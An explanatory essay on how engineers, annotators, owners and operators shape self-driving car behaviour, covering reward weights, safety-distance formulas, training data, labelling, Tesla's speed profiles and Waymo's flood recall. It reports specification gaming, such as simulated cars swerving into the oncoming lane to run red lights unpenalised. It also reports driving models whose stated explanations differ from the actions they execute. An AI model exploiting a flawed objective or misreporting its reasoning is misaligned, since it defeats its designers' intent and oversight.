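A simple calculation shows how much crash risk a reward function allows. Suppose a system earns 1 point per kilometre, loses P points per crash, and scores 0 if it stays parked. If it drives D kilometres for every crash, it scores D − P over that distance, so driving scores higher than parking whenever D is greater than P. Even if a crash loses 100 times as many points as a kilometre earns, a car that crashes every 101 kilometres scores higher by driving than by staying parked.

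Only two of the nine reward functions ranked the crash below staying parked. For each, Knox and colleagues worked out the crash rate at which driving would score the same on average as staying parked. One, used to train a car to cross junctions, gave 1 point for getting across and took away 10 for a crash and 0.01 for every fifth of a second that passed. A car that sat still for the full 20 seconds allowed would score −1. A successful four-second crossing would score 0.8, and a crash halfway across would score −10.1. Driving and waiting therefore score the same on average when the car succeeds in about 83 per cent of its attempts, or roughly five successes for each crash. Since a crossing is about 20 metres long, that means one crash every 0.11 kilometres. For the other, the strictest in the survey, the rate was one crash every 1.02 kilometres.

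For comparison, the researchers estimated how far American drivers travel between crashes reported to the police. They took 16- and 17-year-olds, the age group that crashes most often, and multiplied their risk by 37 to represent a drunk teenager. By these figures, the sober teenager crashes about once every 75,000 kilometres and the drunk one about once every 2,000. A car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would still count as acceptable under even the strictest reward function. In the simple example, P would have to be about 75,000 just to set the standard at that of a sober 17-year-old.

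These estimates are rough because the researchers had to guess the length of some trips, and police reports miss many minor bumps that a simulator would count as collisions. One of the nine reward functions was also for the racing game, where crashing doesn't matter much. But these problems are unlikely to explain a 2,000-fold gap. A more serious limit is that all these papers were academic research. Companies rarely publish their reward functions, so the survey does not show what weights shaped any car that carries passengers.

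Researchers have a practical reason to use small crash penalties. A car crashes constantly at the start of its training, and if each crash carries a large penalty, the easiest way to avoid losing points is to stop moving. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that cars settled at speeds near zero when their reward functions penalised collisions and gave no points for progress. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the car improves, until it reaches a value that would be acceptable on real roads. This seems sensible because it lets the penalty suit learning at first and real driving later.

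They also suggest scoring everything in money, so that designers don't have to invent exchange rates between unlike things. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. At that price, a manoeuvre that adds a one-in-ten-million chance of a death costs $1.16, which an engineer can compare with the cost of fuel or of a passenger's time. Someone would still have to set a price for harms such as frightening a cyclist. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating reward functions, but judged some of the eight checks impractical to do by hand for something as complex as driving.

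### What self-play has changed

Lenient reward functions are still in use. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives a simulated car 1 point for reaching its goal and subtracts 0.75 for a collision. The car can continue after a collision, so if it crashes once and still reaches the goal, it scores 0.25, more than it would get for staying put. But newer research suggests that a lenient formula matters less than the survey implies if the car learns to drive well enough.

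In self-play, many copies of the same software drive around a simulated town together and learn from their encounters. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) trained a network this way over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, without recordings of human drivers. The network then averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in simulation. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) used similar rewards and published the reward weights. Hitting another vehicle at 50 km/h deducts at most 2.4 points and each waypoint adds 0.25, so ten waypoints, or about 50 seconds of driving, are enough to offset the crash.

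A penalty that small does not necessarily make the car reckless. With the higher penalties, a crash also ends the car's run and it loses the points it could have earned later, so a skilful car does best by avoiding crashes altogether. The size of the penalty matters more when the car cannot have both safety and progress, such as when it must either wait at a busy junction or squeeze through a gap.

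Self-play has also let developers choose the weights after training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gave each simulated car random weights and fed them to the network as an input. The same network therefore learned many styles of driving, from cautious to willing to run red lights, and a developer can change its style later without retraining. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) applies the idea to end-to-end models, varying the weights during training and fixing them for use afterwards. This makes the developers' choice easier to find, because it is once again a short list of numbers rather than hidden in a trained network.

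Sisask and colleagues measured how strongly the weights affected driving. Cars with a very low penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but raising the penalty above a quarter of its maximum made no further difference. Pairs in which both cars had collision weights below 0.1 accounted for 1 per cent of the pairs on the road and 8 per cent of the crashes. Nearly half of all crashes involved a car with a weight that low, although fewer than a fifth of pairs would include one. The other car's weight made little difference, presumably because a careful driver can't always avoid a careless one.

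Reversing a weight has a larger effect. *SPACeR* (2025) describes 22 driving policies that share a network design but have different reward weights. Some were highly conservative, while others were rewarded for collisions and drove like adversaries, which made them useful for testing other planners.

Raising a penalty's weight does not help when the formula fails to detect the violation. Sisask and colleagues penalised cars for crossing a line at each red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. Some cars learned to swerve into the oncoming lane to get around the line and run the red light without a penalty. They did this in about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected, even though the penalty was at its highest setting. In most of the other violations, the cars had crossed the line before the light turned red, which the training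 formula allowed but the benchmark did not.

The formula also gave no points for stopping at stop signs, because the city map used in training did not distinguish them from the far more common yield signs. The trained cars mostly stopped only if another vehicle was coming. In 14 per cent of the 117 stop-sign violations that the researchers watched, the car failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The formula gave no points for letting pedestrians cross either. The cars stopped for people waiting at crosswalks in 39 per cent of tests. When a pedestrian was already walking across, the car drove over the crosswalk in front of them in 15 per cent of tests and passed behind them in 71 per cent. The researchers propose new penalties for some of these faults, but they have not found a general way to calculate whether a car has yielded at a line, so the formula cannot reward yielding.

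The people who design driving tests choose weights too. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that the CARLA benchmark penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. The nuPlan benchmark has no penalty for running red lights, but it penalises hard braking and strongly rewards progress, so running a red light can improve a car's score. Tuning a car for nuPlan alone could therefore raise its score while making it worse at obeying traffic lights.

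Some researchers now want to rely less on hand-tuned rewards. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, call extensive reward engineering brittle and labour-intensive. They use a minimal reward for reaching the goal safely and add 30 minutes of recorded human driving, which gives whoever picks the recordings some of the designers' influence. *LearningFlow* (2025) uses language models to suggest the reward terms and rough values for them. With either method, someone should still work out what trade-off between kilometres driven and crashes the result implies.

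### A distance that progress cannot buy

In a weighted sum, a large enough saving in time can outweigh almost any risk. Engineers can prevent this with a constraint, which rules out any path that violates it, however well that path scores. For example, PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, says its learned planner proposes several paths, and a separate safety layer checks them for collisions and violations of other basic limits before the truck follows one. The company's description includes no test results.

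Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of constraints with a mathematical proof behind it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a company that supplies driver-assistance technology. They accept that no car can stop others from crashing into it. Their aim is a car that never causes a crash, and for a car following another one they give a minimum safe distance:

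d = vr·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (vr + a·ρ)²/(2·bmin) − vf²/(2·bmax)

Here vr and vf are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's reaction time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes at bmax while the rear car is still accelerating at a. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts. The third is its stopping distance if it then brakes at bmin, the minimum braking it must apply. The last term subtracts the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

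Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a = 3 and bmax = 8 metres per second squared. With a reaction time of 1 second and bmin = 4, the safe distance is 20 + 1.5 + 66.1 − 25, or about 62.6 metres. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and bmin = 6, it is 10 + 0.4 + 38.5 − 25, or about 23.9 metres. At that speed, the gaps are about 3.1 and 1.2 seconds. The same proof covers both, so a company could call either one safe. Shortening the reaction time alone would reduce the distance to 43.2 metres, so each change accounts for about half of the reduction.

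The parameters therefore still trade safety against progress and comfort. If a car keeps 62.6 metres back, other drivers will constantly move into the gap. A car that keeps 23.9 metres back fits into traffic better, but it must be ready to brake at 6 metres per second squared, which passengers and anyone following close behind would notice. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping classes any braking demand above 5 metres per second squared as an emergency manoeuvre.

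The safe distance also depends on how hard the front car is assumed to brake. If it brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the second car needs 28.9 metres and is 5 metres short in the worst case. The rear car can't know how good the front car's brakes are, and assuming a higher figure to be safe means leaving a longer gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that an infinite value would mean treating every car ahead as if it were standing still. In this example the distances would rise to 87.6 and 48.9 metres, and traffic could not flow normally if every car kept them.

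*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the proof for cars following one another, using a theorem prover (a program that verifies mathematical arguments) to show that no collisions occur in that part of the model. The result holds only if real cars behave within the assumed limits.

### Who fills in the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that, because these parameters determine what a driver may assume about everyone else, regulators should set them. Regulators had set very few by January 2022, when IEEE (2022), an association of engineers that writes technical standards, presented a draft standard on the subject. Its slides listed only two such assumptions in existing regulation: the UN's limit of 5 metres per second squared for ordinary braking, and a German rule that lets an automated car assume the vehicle ahead will brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared.

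The association published the standard, IEEE 2846, that April. It lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model must include in a set of common situations, such as how hard the car ahead might brake or how fast a pedestrian might move. The slides show these limits as symbols without values. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) notes that the standard does not prescribe how the automated car itself should behave, include a procedure for assessing whether a car conforms, or guarantee that two conforming cars will be safe around each other. So one company's cars could follow at 62.6 metres and another's at 23.9, and both could conform.

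IEEE's working group states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system and that errors in perception and prediction, which mattered most in the Tempe crash, are outside its scope. A 2025 amendment added lane changes and more types of road user. A separate 2024 guide describes ways to find suitable values for the assumptions, but following it is voluntary. According to *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024), the standard leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers.

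Measurements of real traffic can narrow the choice. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, used recorded traffic to calculate numerical limits for the standard's assumptions. But data cannot determine how unusual a behaviour the car should allow for. In the research that IEEE reviewed, pedestrians at intersections averaged between 1.5 and 1.9 metres per second, with a maximum of 4.6 in one source and 12.4 in another, which is about the top speed of the fastest sprinters in history. A car that always allowed for that speed would have to drive through town very slowly, but if it allowed only for walking pace, it would be unprepared for a child running after a ball. The standard covers "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, defined as technically possible and occurring at a credible or measurable rate. Children run into roads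 at a measurable rate, so a manufacturer can hardly leave them out, but it still has to choose the running speed to design for.

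## What do training data and annotators teach the car?

A network that learns to drive from recordings can learn how fast a child might run into the road without anyone specifying it, provided the recordings include children running. People influence such a car by deciding what to record, which recordings to keep and how to label them.

### From the road to the training set

Most driving is uneventful. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) estimates that driving straight and making regular turns account for about 90 per cent of the manoeuvres in nuScenes, one of the datasets used to build Autoware's pedestrian detector. A network trained on everything a fleet records would be trained mostly on staying in its lane, so engineers discard nearly all of those recordings.

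*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public Waymo dataset of 4,021 short clips of rare situations, meant for end-to-end models. To test their selection method, Waymo's researchers applied it to 6.4 million miles of recent driving. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1 per cent. Human reviewers then rejected about 70 per cent of that as too ordinary, which left roughly 2,000 miles.

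The filters look for situations that the engineers listed in advance. The dataset has 11 categories, such as construction, cut-ins and debris on the road. The "cyclists" category covers groups of cyclists and cyclists losing control nearby, so a lone cyclist riding steadily would have to qualify under another category. The filters also rely on labels from Waymo's existing software. If that software failed to detect an object, the filters will probably miss the clip, even though a new network could learn a lot from it. Xu and colleagues partly make up for this by including a category of hand-picked scenes and using the language model Gemini to search for unusual objects.

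Drivers can also select training data by taking over from the car. For *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected 11,162 usable recordings from cars with driver assistance in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The cars save the 30 seconds before and after a driver or safety tester takes over. This method finds moments when a person was unhappy with the car, but it misses dangers that the person didn't notice. A company can also deliberately record situations its cars rarely meet, as Waymo did with school buses in Austin.

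### Labels and disagreements

Annotators usually choose from a fixed list of answers. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the labelling scheme for a driving model from the chipmaker Nvidia. For each clip, an annotator picks at most one decision about speed, from a list of seven, and at most one about steering, from a list of eight. Slowing behind a moving car counts as "following", while slowing for a pedestrian counts as "yielding". If the car stops in a queue at a red light, the annotator should give the stopped car ahead as the cause. The guidelines treat the light as a background condition unless the car is first in the queue. Many drivers would say they had stopped for the light, which is also defensible, but the model will learn the answer in the guidelines.

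Nvidia's annotators also remove clips that show illegal or unsafe driving. *DriveAction* (2025), a test for driving models, takes its correct answers from what real drivers did, after reviewers removed accidental inputs, unexplained stops and offences such as crossing solid lane markings. Filters like these stop a model from learning offences, but they can also remove sensible rule-breaking, such as crossing a solid line to get around a broken-down lorry. Nvidia's list has an entry for briefly crossing a lane line to avoid a hazard, but annotators remove such a clip from the training set if they think the manoeuvre was illegal.

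Two annotators may label the same clip differently. At Nvidia, a second annotator checks every human label, and experienced auditors check 10 to 20 per cent again. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, a study of pedestrian detectors, had two annotators independently judge the age group and gender of people in street photographs, with an arbitrator to help settle conflicts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

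κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Correcting for chance matters because only about 3 per cent of the pedestrians were children. Two annotators who each labelled a random 3 per cent of pedestrians as children would still agree 94 per cent of the time. With the same share labelled as children, agreement on 99 per cent of cases would give a kappa of about 0.83. Li and colleagues' values were high, ranging from 0.83 to 0.93 for age and from 0.80 to 0.87 for gender.

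Consistent labels can still be wrong. For example, both annotators might take a tall 13-year-old for an adult. The final labels also don't show which cases were disputed, because a label the arbitrator settled looks the same as one that nobody disputed. Sometimes researchers leave out the hard cases. Li and colleagues also wanted to label the weather, but in 1,856 of 5,933 images neither the annotators nor the arbitrator could tell whether it was raining, so they gave those images no weather label. Their results for rain therefore come from the scenes where it was easiest to tell whether it was raining.

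### Which pedestrians the detectors miss

Li and colleagues used these labels to test eight detectors from published research on 8,311 images from four datasets. They counted a pedestrian as missed if none of the detector's boxes sufficiently overlapped the pedestrian's box in the dataset. The table gives the average percentage of each group that the detectors missed.

| Group | Overall | Day | Night |
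|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8 | 18.8 | 37.7 |
| Children | 43.9 | 41.3 | 63.2 |
| Men | 20.3 | 17.2 | 33.2 |
| Women | 21.5 | 17.3 | 36.6 |
| Lighter skin | 30.2 | 27.3 | 47.2 |
| Darker skin | 29.7 | 27.2 | 44.0 |

All eight detectors missed children more often than adults, by an average of 20.14 percentage points. Even Faster R-CNN, one of the most accurate, missed 26 per cent of children and 5 per cent of adults.

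The average gap by skin tone was only 0.44 points and not statistically significant. Three detectors did show a significant gap, missing lighter-skinned people two to four points more often. The evidence on skin tone is weaker than the evidence on age, because the skin-tone labels covered only one American dataset, with 789 darker-skinned pedestrians. The detectors missed men and women at almost the same rate by day, but at night they missed women 3.4 points more often.

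Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because children are small. The children took up less of the image than most adults, as did the pedestrians the detectors missed. Children may also be rare in the training images, as they were in these test images. Adding more pictures of children would help with rarity, but a distant child would still cover few pixels, so a sharper camera or a lidar might help more if size is the cause. Comparing detection rates for children and for adults who appear equally small would help separate the two causes.

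These percentages do not measure how often a robotaxi misses a child, because the detectors were tested on single photographs, while a car's cameras capture many frames each second and Waymo's cars also use lidar and radar. The figure for children at night is also less certain because the European night-time dataset included only 68 children. But children appear small to any camera, and the gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset, so a company should have to show that its own system has closed it.

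### What Tesla's annotators said

In 2024, Business Insider published two reports about the people who label video from Tesla customers' cars to improve the company's driver assistance. It interviewed 17 current and former workers for the second, published in September, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs*. In a passage quoted by Quartz, seven workers described a sometimes relaxed attitude to traffic rules. Some said they had been told to ignore "No Turn on Red" and "No U-Turn" signs, which meant not training the system to obey them. One former worker thought the idea was "to train it to drive like a human would".

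Working conditions may also have affected the labels. *Tesla Autopilot staff allegedly told to ignore road rules when training system* (2024) reports that workers could get clips from many different countries in a single workflow and had to know the local rules for each. Quartz adds that Tesla used software to set how long each clip should take, and that annotators who were consistently slower were likely to get poor reviews. This time pressure would give annotators a reason not to look up a foreign road sign they were unsure about.

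Neither InsideEVs nor Quartz quotes a response from Tesla. The interviews are fairly good evidence that some annotators received this instruction, since the workers were describing their own jobs, but much weaker evidence of how the cars behave. "Some workers" could mean two or ten, and nobody outside Tesla knows how many clips they labelled this way. Another team might have labelled the signs, or later training might have taught the system to obey them. The labels that former workers described may also have been for the software that Tesla replaced with an end-to-end network that year. Testing particular software versions at junctions with these signs would show what the cars do, but linking that behaviour to the instruction would also require Tesla's labelling records. Because the system is driver assistance, the driver is responsible for stopping an illegal turn.

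For the first report, in July, Business Insider spoke to more than a dozen current and former workers, all but one of them anonymously, according to Electrek (2024). They said clips from Elon Musk's own cars received meticulous scrutiny, and data from YouTubers and other high-profile drivers got "VIP" treatment. If that is right, the software would have improved most on the roads these people use. Their videos would then be a poor guide to how it drives elsewhere, even if they showed every drive accurately.

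### Copying the driver

The Tesla worker's remark about driving like a human describes imitation learning fairly well. Training reduces the difference between the network's actions and the human's, whether or not the human drove well. Suppose the recorded drivers average 57 km/h on a road with a limit of 50. A network that drives at 50 has a larger error than one that drives at 57, so training pushes it towards speeding unless engineers remove the speeding drivers from the data or impose the limit separately.

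Driving software can learn different styles depending on whom it copies. In an early experiment reported in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016), researchers used the same method to train software on human demonstrations of three driving styles in a highway simulation. The aggressive demonstrator averaged 158 km/h and spent 3.5 seconds behind other cars, while the tailgater averaged 115 km/h and spent 99.5 seconds behind them. The software learned to drive similarly to each demonstrator.

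Even recordings of good drivers leave gaps in what a network can learn. A recording contains only the path the driver took, so it doesn't show whether other paths would have been just as good or ended in a crash. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) tries to solve this problem by having software generate and score other paths. Good drivers also rarely get into trouble, so their recordings seldom show how to get out of it. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) describes a network trained on more than 100,000 miles of city driving. Adding reinforcement learning with a simple reward function cut its failures by over 38 per cent in the most difficult scenarios.

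The driver may also react to something the car's sensors cannot detect. A driver might slow down after seeing a child's feet under a parked van. If the cameras miss the feet, the network trains on an example of slowing down for no visible reason. *IGDrivSim* (2024) calls this mismatch the imitation gap. In its experiments, a simulated car struggled to learn good driving from human demonstrations alone when researchers limited what it could observe.

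Recordings of takeovers should be especially useful because they show people correcting the car, but drivers often react late and sometimes take over for no good reason. Ren and colleagues tested how much these flaws matter in simulations reconstructed from real scenes. The original model succeeded in 70.87 per cent of them, and training it to copy the takeovers raised this to 75.30 per cent.

The researchers then changed what the network should copy. They shifted the human corrections earlier in half-second steps, added variations of the model's own plans, and trained a second network to score these candidate paths. A candidate replaced the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover and if its score was clearly higher. Success rose to 81.60 per cent, so direct copying had achieved well under half of the available improvement. The driver still influences the result, because the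 scoring network learns to give lower scores to the recorded path before every takeover, even when a nervous driver interrupted a good manoeuvre.

### The right action for the wrong reason

A network can also learn to connect the right action with the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to brake from video showing both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking very accurately from the light alone, without using pedestrians as a cue. But when the network drives the car itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it doesn't brake.

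The same thing can happen with less obvious cues. In an earlier experiment cited by de Haan and colleagues, Wang and colleagues trained two versions of a network to drive in a realistic video game. One version also received the car's recent positions. It was better at predicting what human drivers did in recordings it had not seen. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance the other version did (145 against 269) and averaged nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4), although the collision counts varied widely. A car that was braking a moment ago is usually still braking, so the network can easily predict the driver's next action from the car's recent movement. Once the network is in control, that movement results from its own decisions, so it tends to repeat its mistakes.

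Engineers therefore influence the car by choosing its inputs, and they can choose badly if they rely on the wrong test. If they had chosen between these two networks by how well each predicted what human drivers would do, they would have chosen the one that drove worse.

Later researchers have found several forms of the problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes the "inertia" problem, in which a network that receives the car's speed as input learns that a stopped car stays stopped, and the "copycat" problem, in which the network repeats its previous action. Each form has needed either its own fix or the expensive remedy of asking a human expert what to do in the situations that the network's driving leads to. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) offers one such fix, which processes the car's own motion separately from the scene to make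 it harder for the planner to rely on that motion.

### Marks out of ten

A network can learn from people's judgements of several possible paths instead of copying what a driver did. Collecting these judgements involves many decisions. In Waymo's dataset, a human rater finds the moment in each clip when the critical event becomes visible. Software generates up to 64 paths from there and narrows them to a varied set, usually fewer than 12. Raters pick three, at least one of which must be good, and score each from 0 to 10.

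Every path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They may deduct more when several faults occur together. Taken literally, these rules give a path with one safety problem 8 points, the same as a path that brakes unnecessarily and is inefficient. Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the lowest score for a safe and feasible path, so a path whose only fault is a near miss could still count as safe. Raters may well be stricter in practice. The deductions act like the weights in a cost function, because they set how much each fault counts against a path.

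A formula then compares the model's planned path with the three rated ones. A planned path that is close enough to a rated path gets that path's score. At about 40 km/h or more, it must be within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways of the rated path three seconds ahead. A path that passes a cyclist 90 centimetres closer than the one the raters approved could therefore still get full marks. Beyond those limits the score falls steeply, but never below 4, so a model gets 4 points whether it follows a path rated 1 or goes far from all three rated paths.

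These details affect driving once developers use the score as a reward. According to Xu and colleagues, the developers of the Poutine model did this, and it scored 7.99 on Waymo's test. The developers of a similar model, AutoVLA, instead rewarded closeness to the path the car took, and it scored 7.56. Xu and colleagues see the choice of reward as the main reason this stage of training helped Poutine more, although the two models also used different training data. Some of Poutine's advantage is to be expected, because it was trained on the measure used in the test. Its higher score reflects better driving only to the extent that the raters and the formula are right about what good driving is. Waymo has published ratings for 479 clips, or about 1,400 paths, so a small number of judgements can have a large effect.

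Wagner and colleagues set their standards differently, giving 10 points to a path like an expert driver's, 7 to one at the wrong speed, 4 to one that ignores the navigation instruction, 1 to leaving the road and 0 to a crash. They made the "wrong speed" examples by raising or lowering the expert's average speed by 20 per cent, so driving too slowly loses as many points as driving too fast.

*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) proposes asking annotators which of two paths is more ethical. In its reward model, the probability of preferring path A to path B would be 1/(1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B))), where R_A and R_B are the paths' rewards. Equal rewards mean an even split, and a difference of 1 in A's favour means that 73 per cent prefer A. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer A, the fitted difference is about 0.4. But a car that always takes the path with the higher reward will take A every time, so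 the views of the other 40 per cent will not affect what it does.

Such disagreement is likely, because people want different things from a driver. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) describes driving preferences as inherently subjective, and its researchers used comparisons between drives in a racing game to build separate reward models for fast, aggressive and timid styles. More comparisons don't guarantee that a reward model learns what people care about. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, reports that reward models in three robot tasks relied on the wrong cues even with large numbers of comparisons.

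The "preferences" in training data can come from software rather than from a person. In *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), software scores the paths and sorts them into preferred, rejected and middling, using two thresholds the researchers chose. Human judgement goes into the scoring formula and the thresholds, but no one looks at the individual paths.

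### Teaching a car to explain itself

Some newer models generate a short explanation before they choose a path, and learn to do so from explanations written by annotators. Nvidia's annotators first watch two seconds of video and note what might influence the driver. They then watch the next six seconds, identify the driver's decision and write an explanation that links it to what they noted. Without this separation, annotators might write that the car slowed because a cyclist swerved, when the cyclist swerved only afterwards. The model would then learn to explain decisions by events that had not yet happened.

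People write only a small part of these explanations. *Alpamayo-R1* recommends human-checked labels for about 10 per cent of the data, while language models such as GPT-5 produce labels on a large scale. GPT-5 also graded the automatic labels in a test set of 2,000 samples by answering true-or-false questions about the decision and its causes. Its grades matched those of human graders 92 per cent of the time, which measures how well GPT-5 grades, not how many of the explanations are correct. Using the same model to write and grade labels also makes shared mistakes easier to miss.

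Learning to explain accidents can change how a model drives without improving its understanding of the road. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) trained five models on videos of accidents, with and without explanations of what would have prevented the accident. All five became better at stopping when they should and worse at keeping their speed when they should. In the model whose stopping changed most, the share of correct decisions rose from 21.7 to 45.7 per cent when stopping was right and fell from 59.3 to 45.1 per cent when keeping speed was right.

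The explanations did not change which parts of the image the models attended to. When the researchers covered an object that had caused the accident, the models changed their decisions about as often as when an irrelevant object was covered, whereas people changed theirs only when the object mattered. A model's stated action can also differ from the one it executes. Wagner and colleagues found that the two disagreed in 50 to 97 per cent of unusual scenarios, depending on the model. In Oh and Lee's experiment, the explanations mainly made the models more cautious, which an engineer could also have done by raising a weight.

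## What can owners, fleet operators and remote staff change after the car is built?

After a car is built and trained, owners, fleet operators and remote staff can change some of its behaviour, but only by choosing from the options that engineers have given them. A Tesla owner can make the car drive faster by choosing a setting from a menu. A robotaxi company can close a road to its whole fleet within hours, and its remote staff can influence a manoeuvre while it is happening.

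### From Sloth to Mad Max

In October 2025, Tesla added two speed profiles to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its driver-assistance system. Sloth drives more slowly than the existing Chill profile. Mad Max "comes with higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than Hurry, according to release notes quoted by Electrek. *Tesla Rolls Out FSD 14.1.2 with Faster, More Assertive ‘Mad Max’ Mode* (Tesla North, 2025) describes early users' reports that Mad Max reached 85 mph on highways, 5 mph above Hurry's limit. With the same braking, a car needs about 13 per cent more distance to stop from 85 mph than from 80, and about 71 per cent more than from 65.

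Drivers can already speed using ordinary cruise control, which in many cars will hold 85 mph, but they set that speed themselves. When they choose a Tesla profile, they pick a driving style, and Tesla's software sets the speed based on the profile, the speed limit and the surrounding traffic. According to the release notes collected in Tessie's *Version 2026.4.5*, the chosen speed "may differ from the speed limit" and the driver is responsible for it at all times. Both the driver and Tesla's engineers therefore contribute when a car speeds in Mad Max mode, but only Tesla can test beforehand what speeds each profile will produce on which roads. Some writers have proposed that owners should also choose how their cars share risk between passengers and other people. Tesla's profiles offer no such setting, although a driver who picks Mad Max probably adds to the risk for everyone nearby.

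Drivers soon posted on social media that cars in Mad Max mode were exceeding speed limits. Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* also mentions reports of cars rolling through stop signs. Shepardson reported for Reuters that NHTSA contacted Tesla for more information and told reporters that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle". Tesla did not immediately comment, but it reposted a message praising how the mode weaves through traffic and recommending it to anyone running late.

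NHTSA is right about who is driving, but that doesn't settle whether Tesla should offer the mode. A setting that drivers choose has led to a recall before. In 2020, Tesla began giving some customers a test version of Full Self-Driving with an optional rolling-stop feature. With it on, a car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Tesla knew of no crashes involving the feature, but after discussions with NHTSA it recalled about 54,000 cars in early 2022 and disabled the feature with a software update. The feature counted as a safety defect even though drivers had chosen to turn it on and had a duty to supervise the car.

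The rolling stop was easy to remove because it was an explicitly programmed feature, and it broke the law whenever it worked as intended. If cars in Mad Max mode do roll through stop signs, Tesla's newer end-to-end network may have learned this from human drivers, and Tesla may have no single feature to switch off.

NHTSA was already investigating Tesla over other traffic offences. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened that case on 7 October 2025 and covers about 2.9 million cars. In December the agency sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a long list of questions about running red lights, entering oncoming lanes, misusing lanes at junctions and ignoring signals at railway crossings, but not about speeding. For each incident, NHTSA requested 33 pieces of information, including whether the owner had bought the software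 or was on a free trial, but not which speed profile was on. The profile may appear in the vehicle logs that NHTSA also requested. But the agency did not request the number of miles driven in each profile, which is needed to tell whether cars in Mad Max mode break the law more often per mile than cars in Chill.

Tesla asked for more time in January 2026 because it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, and NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for part of the response to 23 February. CBT News listed the red-light investigation as active that spring. NHTSA appears to have published no finding about Mad Max, and the mode was still in Tesla's release notes in 2026.

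A newer complaint concerns Tesla's driverless taxis, which have no driver for the regulator to hold responsible. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), a member of the public petitioned the agency in September to investigate whether Robotaxis speed in school zones. The petition concerns about 1,000 cars, and its supporting evidence is three links to videos. NHTSA opened a review in October to decide whether to grant the petition. If the cars do speed, the cause could be a fleet-wide speed setting, an out-of-date map or a sign that the software failed to read, and Tesla would be responsible for correcting any of these.

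### Keeping cars away from floods

A fleet operator's decision can change what thousands of cars do on the same day. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove into it. That day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall the systems in 3,791 vehicles.

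This interim fix kept cars away from faster roads at times and places where flooding was more likely, but it did not change how a car responds to water. Waymo could do this within hours because it owns every affected car and sets the limits centrally. The permanent remedy took longer. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) described it as still under development on 11 May.

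The restrictions were a sensible first step, but they depend on someone predicting the flood. A burst water main can flood a road on a dry day, and heavy rain can arrive before anyone updates the controls. Waymo called its restrictions "additional", which suggests that it already had some, and those had not kept this car out of the water. The operator also has to decide how much flood risk justifies closing a road. Closing roads too readily leaves people without taxis whenever it rains, but if the operator waits too long, a car may lose control in deep water.

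Operators can also change how many cars are in service. A robotaxi fleet without drivers can still run short of remote staff, so Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reduces the number of available cars if those staff become too busy.

### How a car gets help from a person

Remote staff choose their advice after a situation arises, but engineers decide in advance when a car will request help, which answers staff can give and when the car can ignore them. In early 2026, Zoox, Waymo, Tesla and four other companies described these arrangements in letters to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts.

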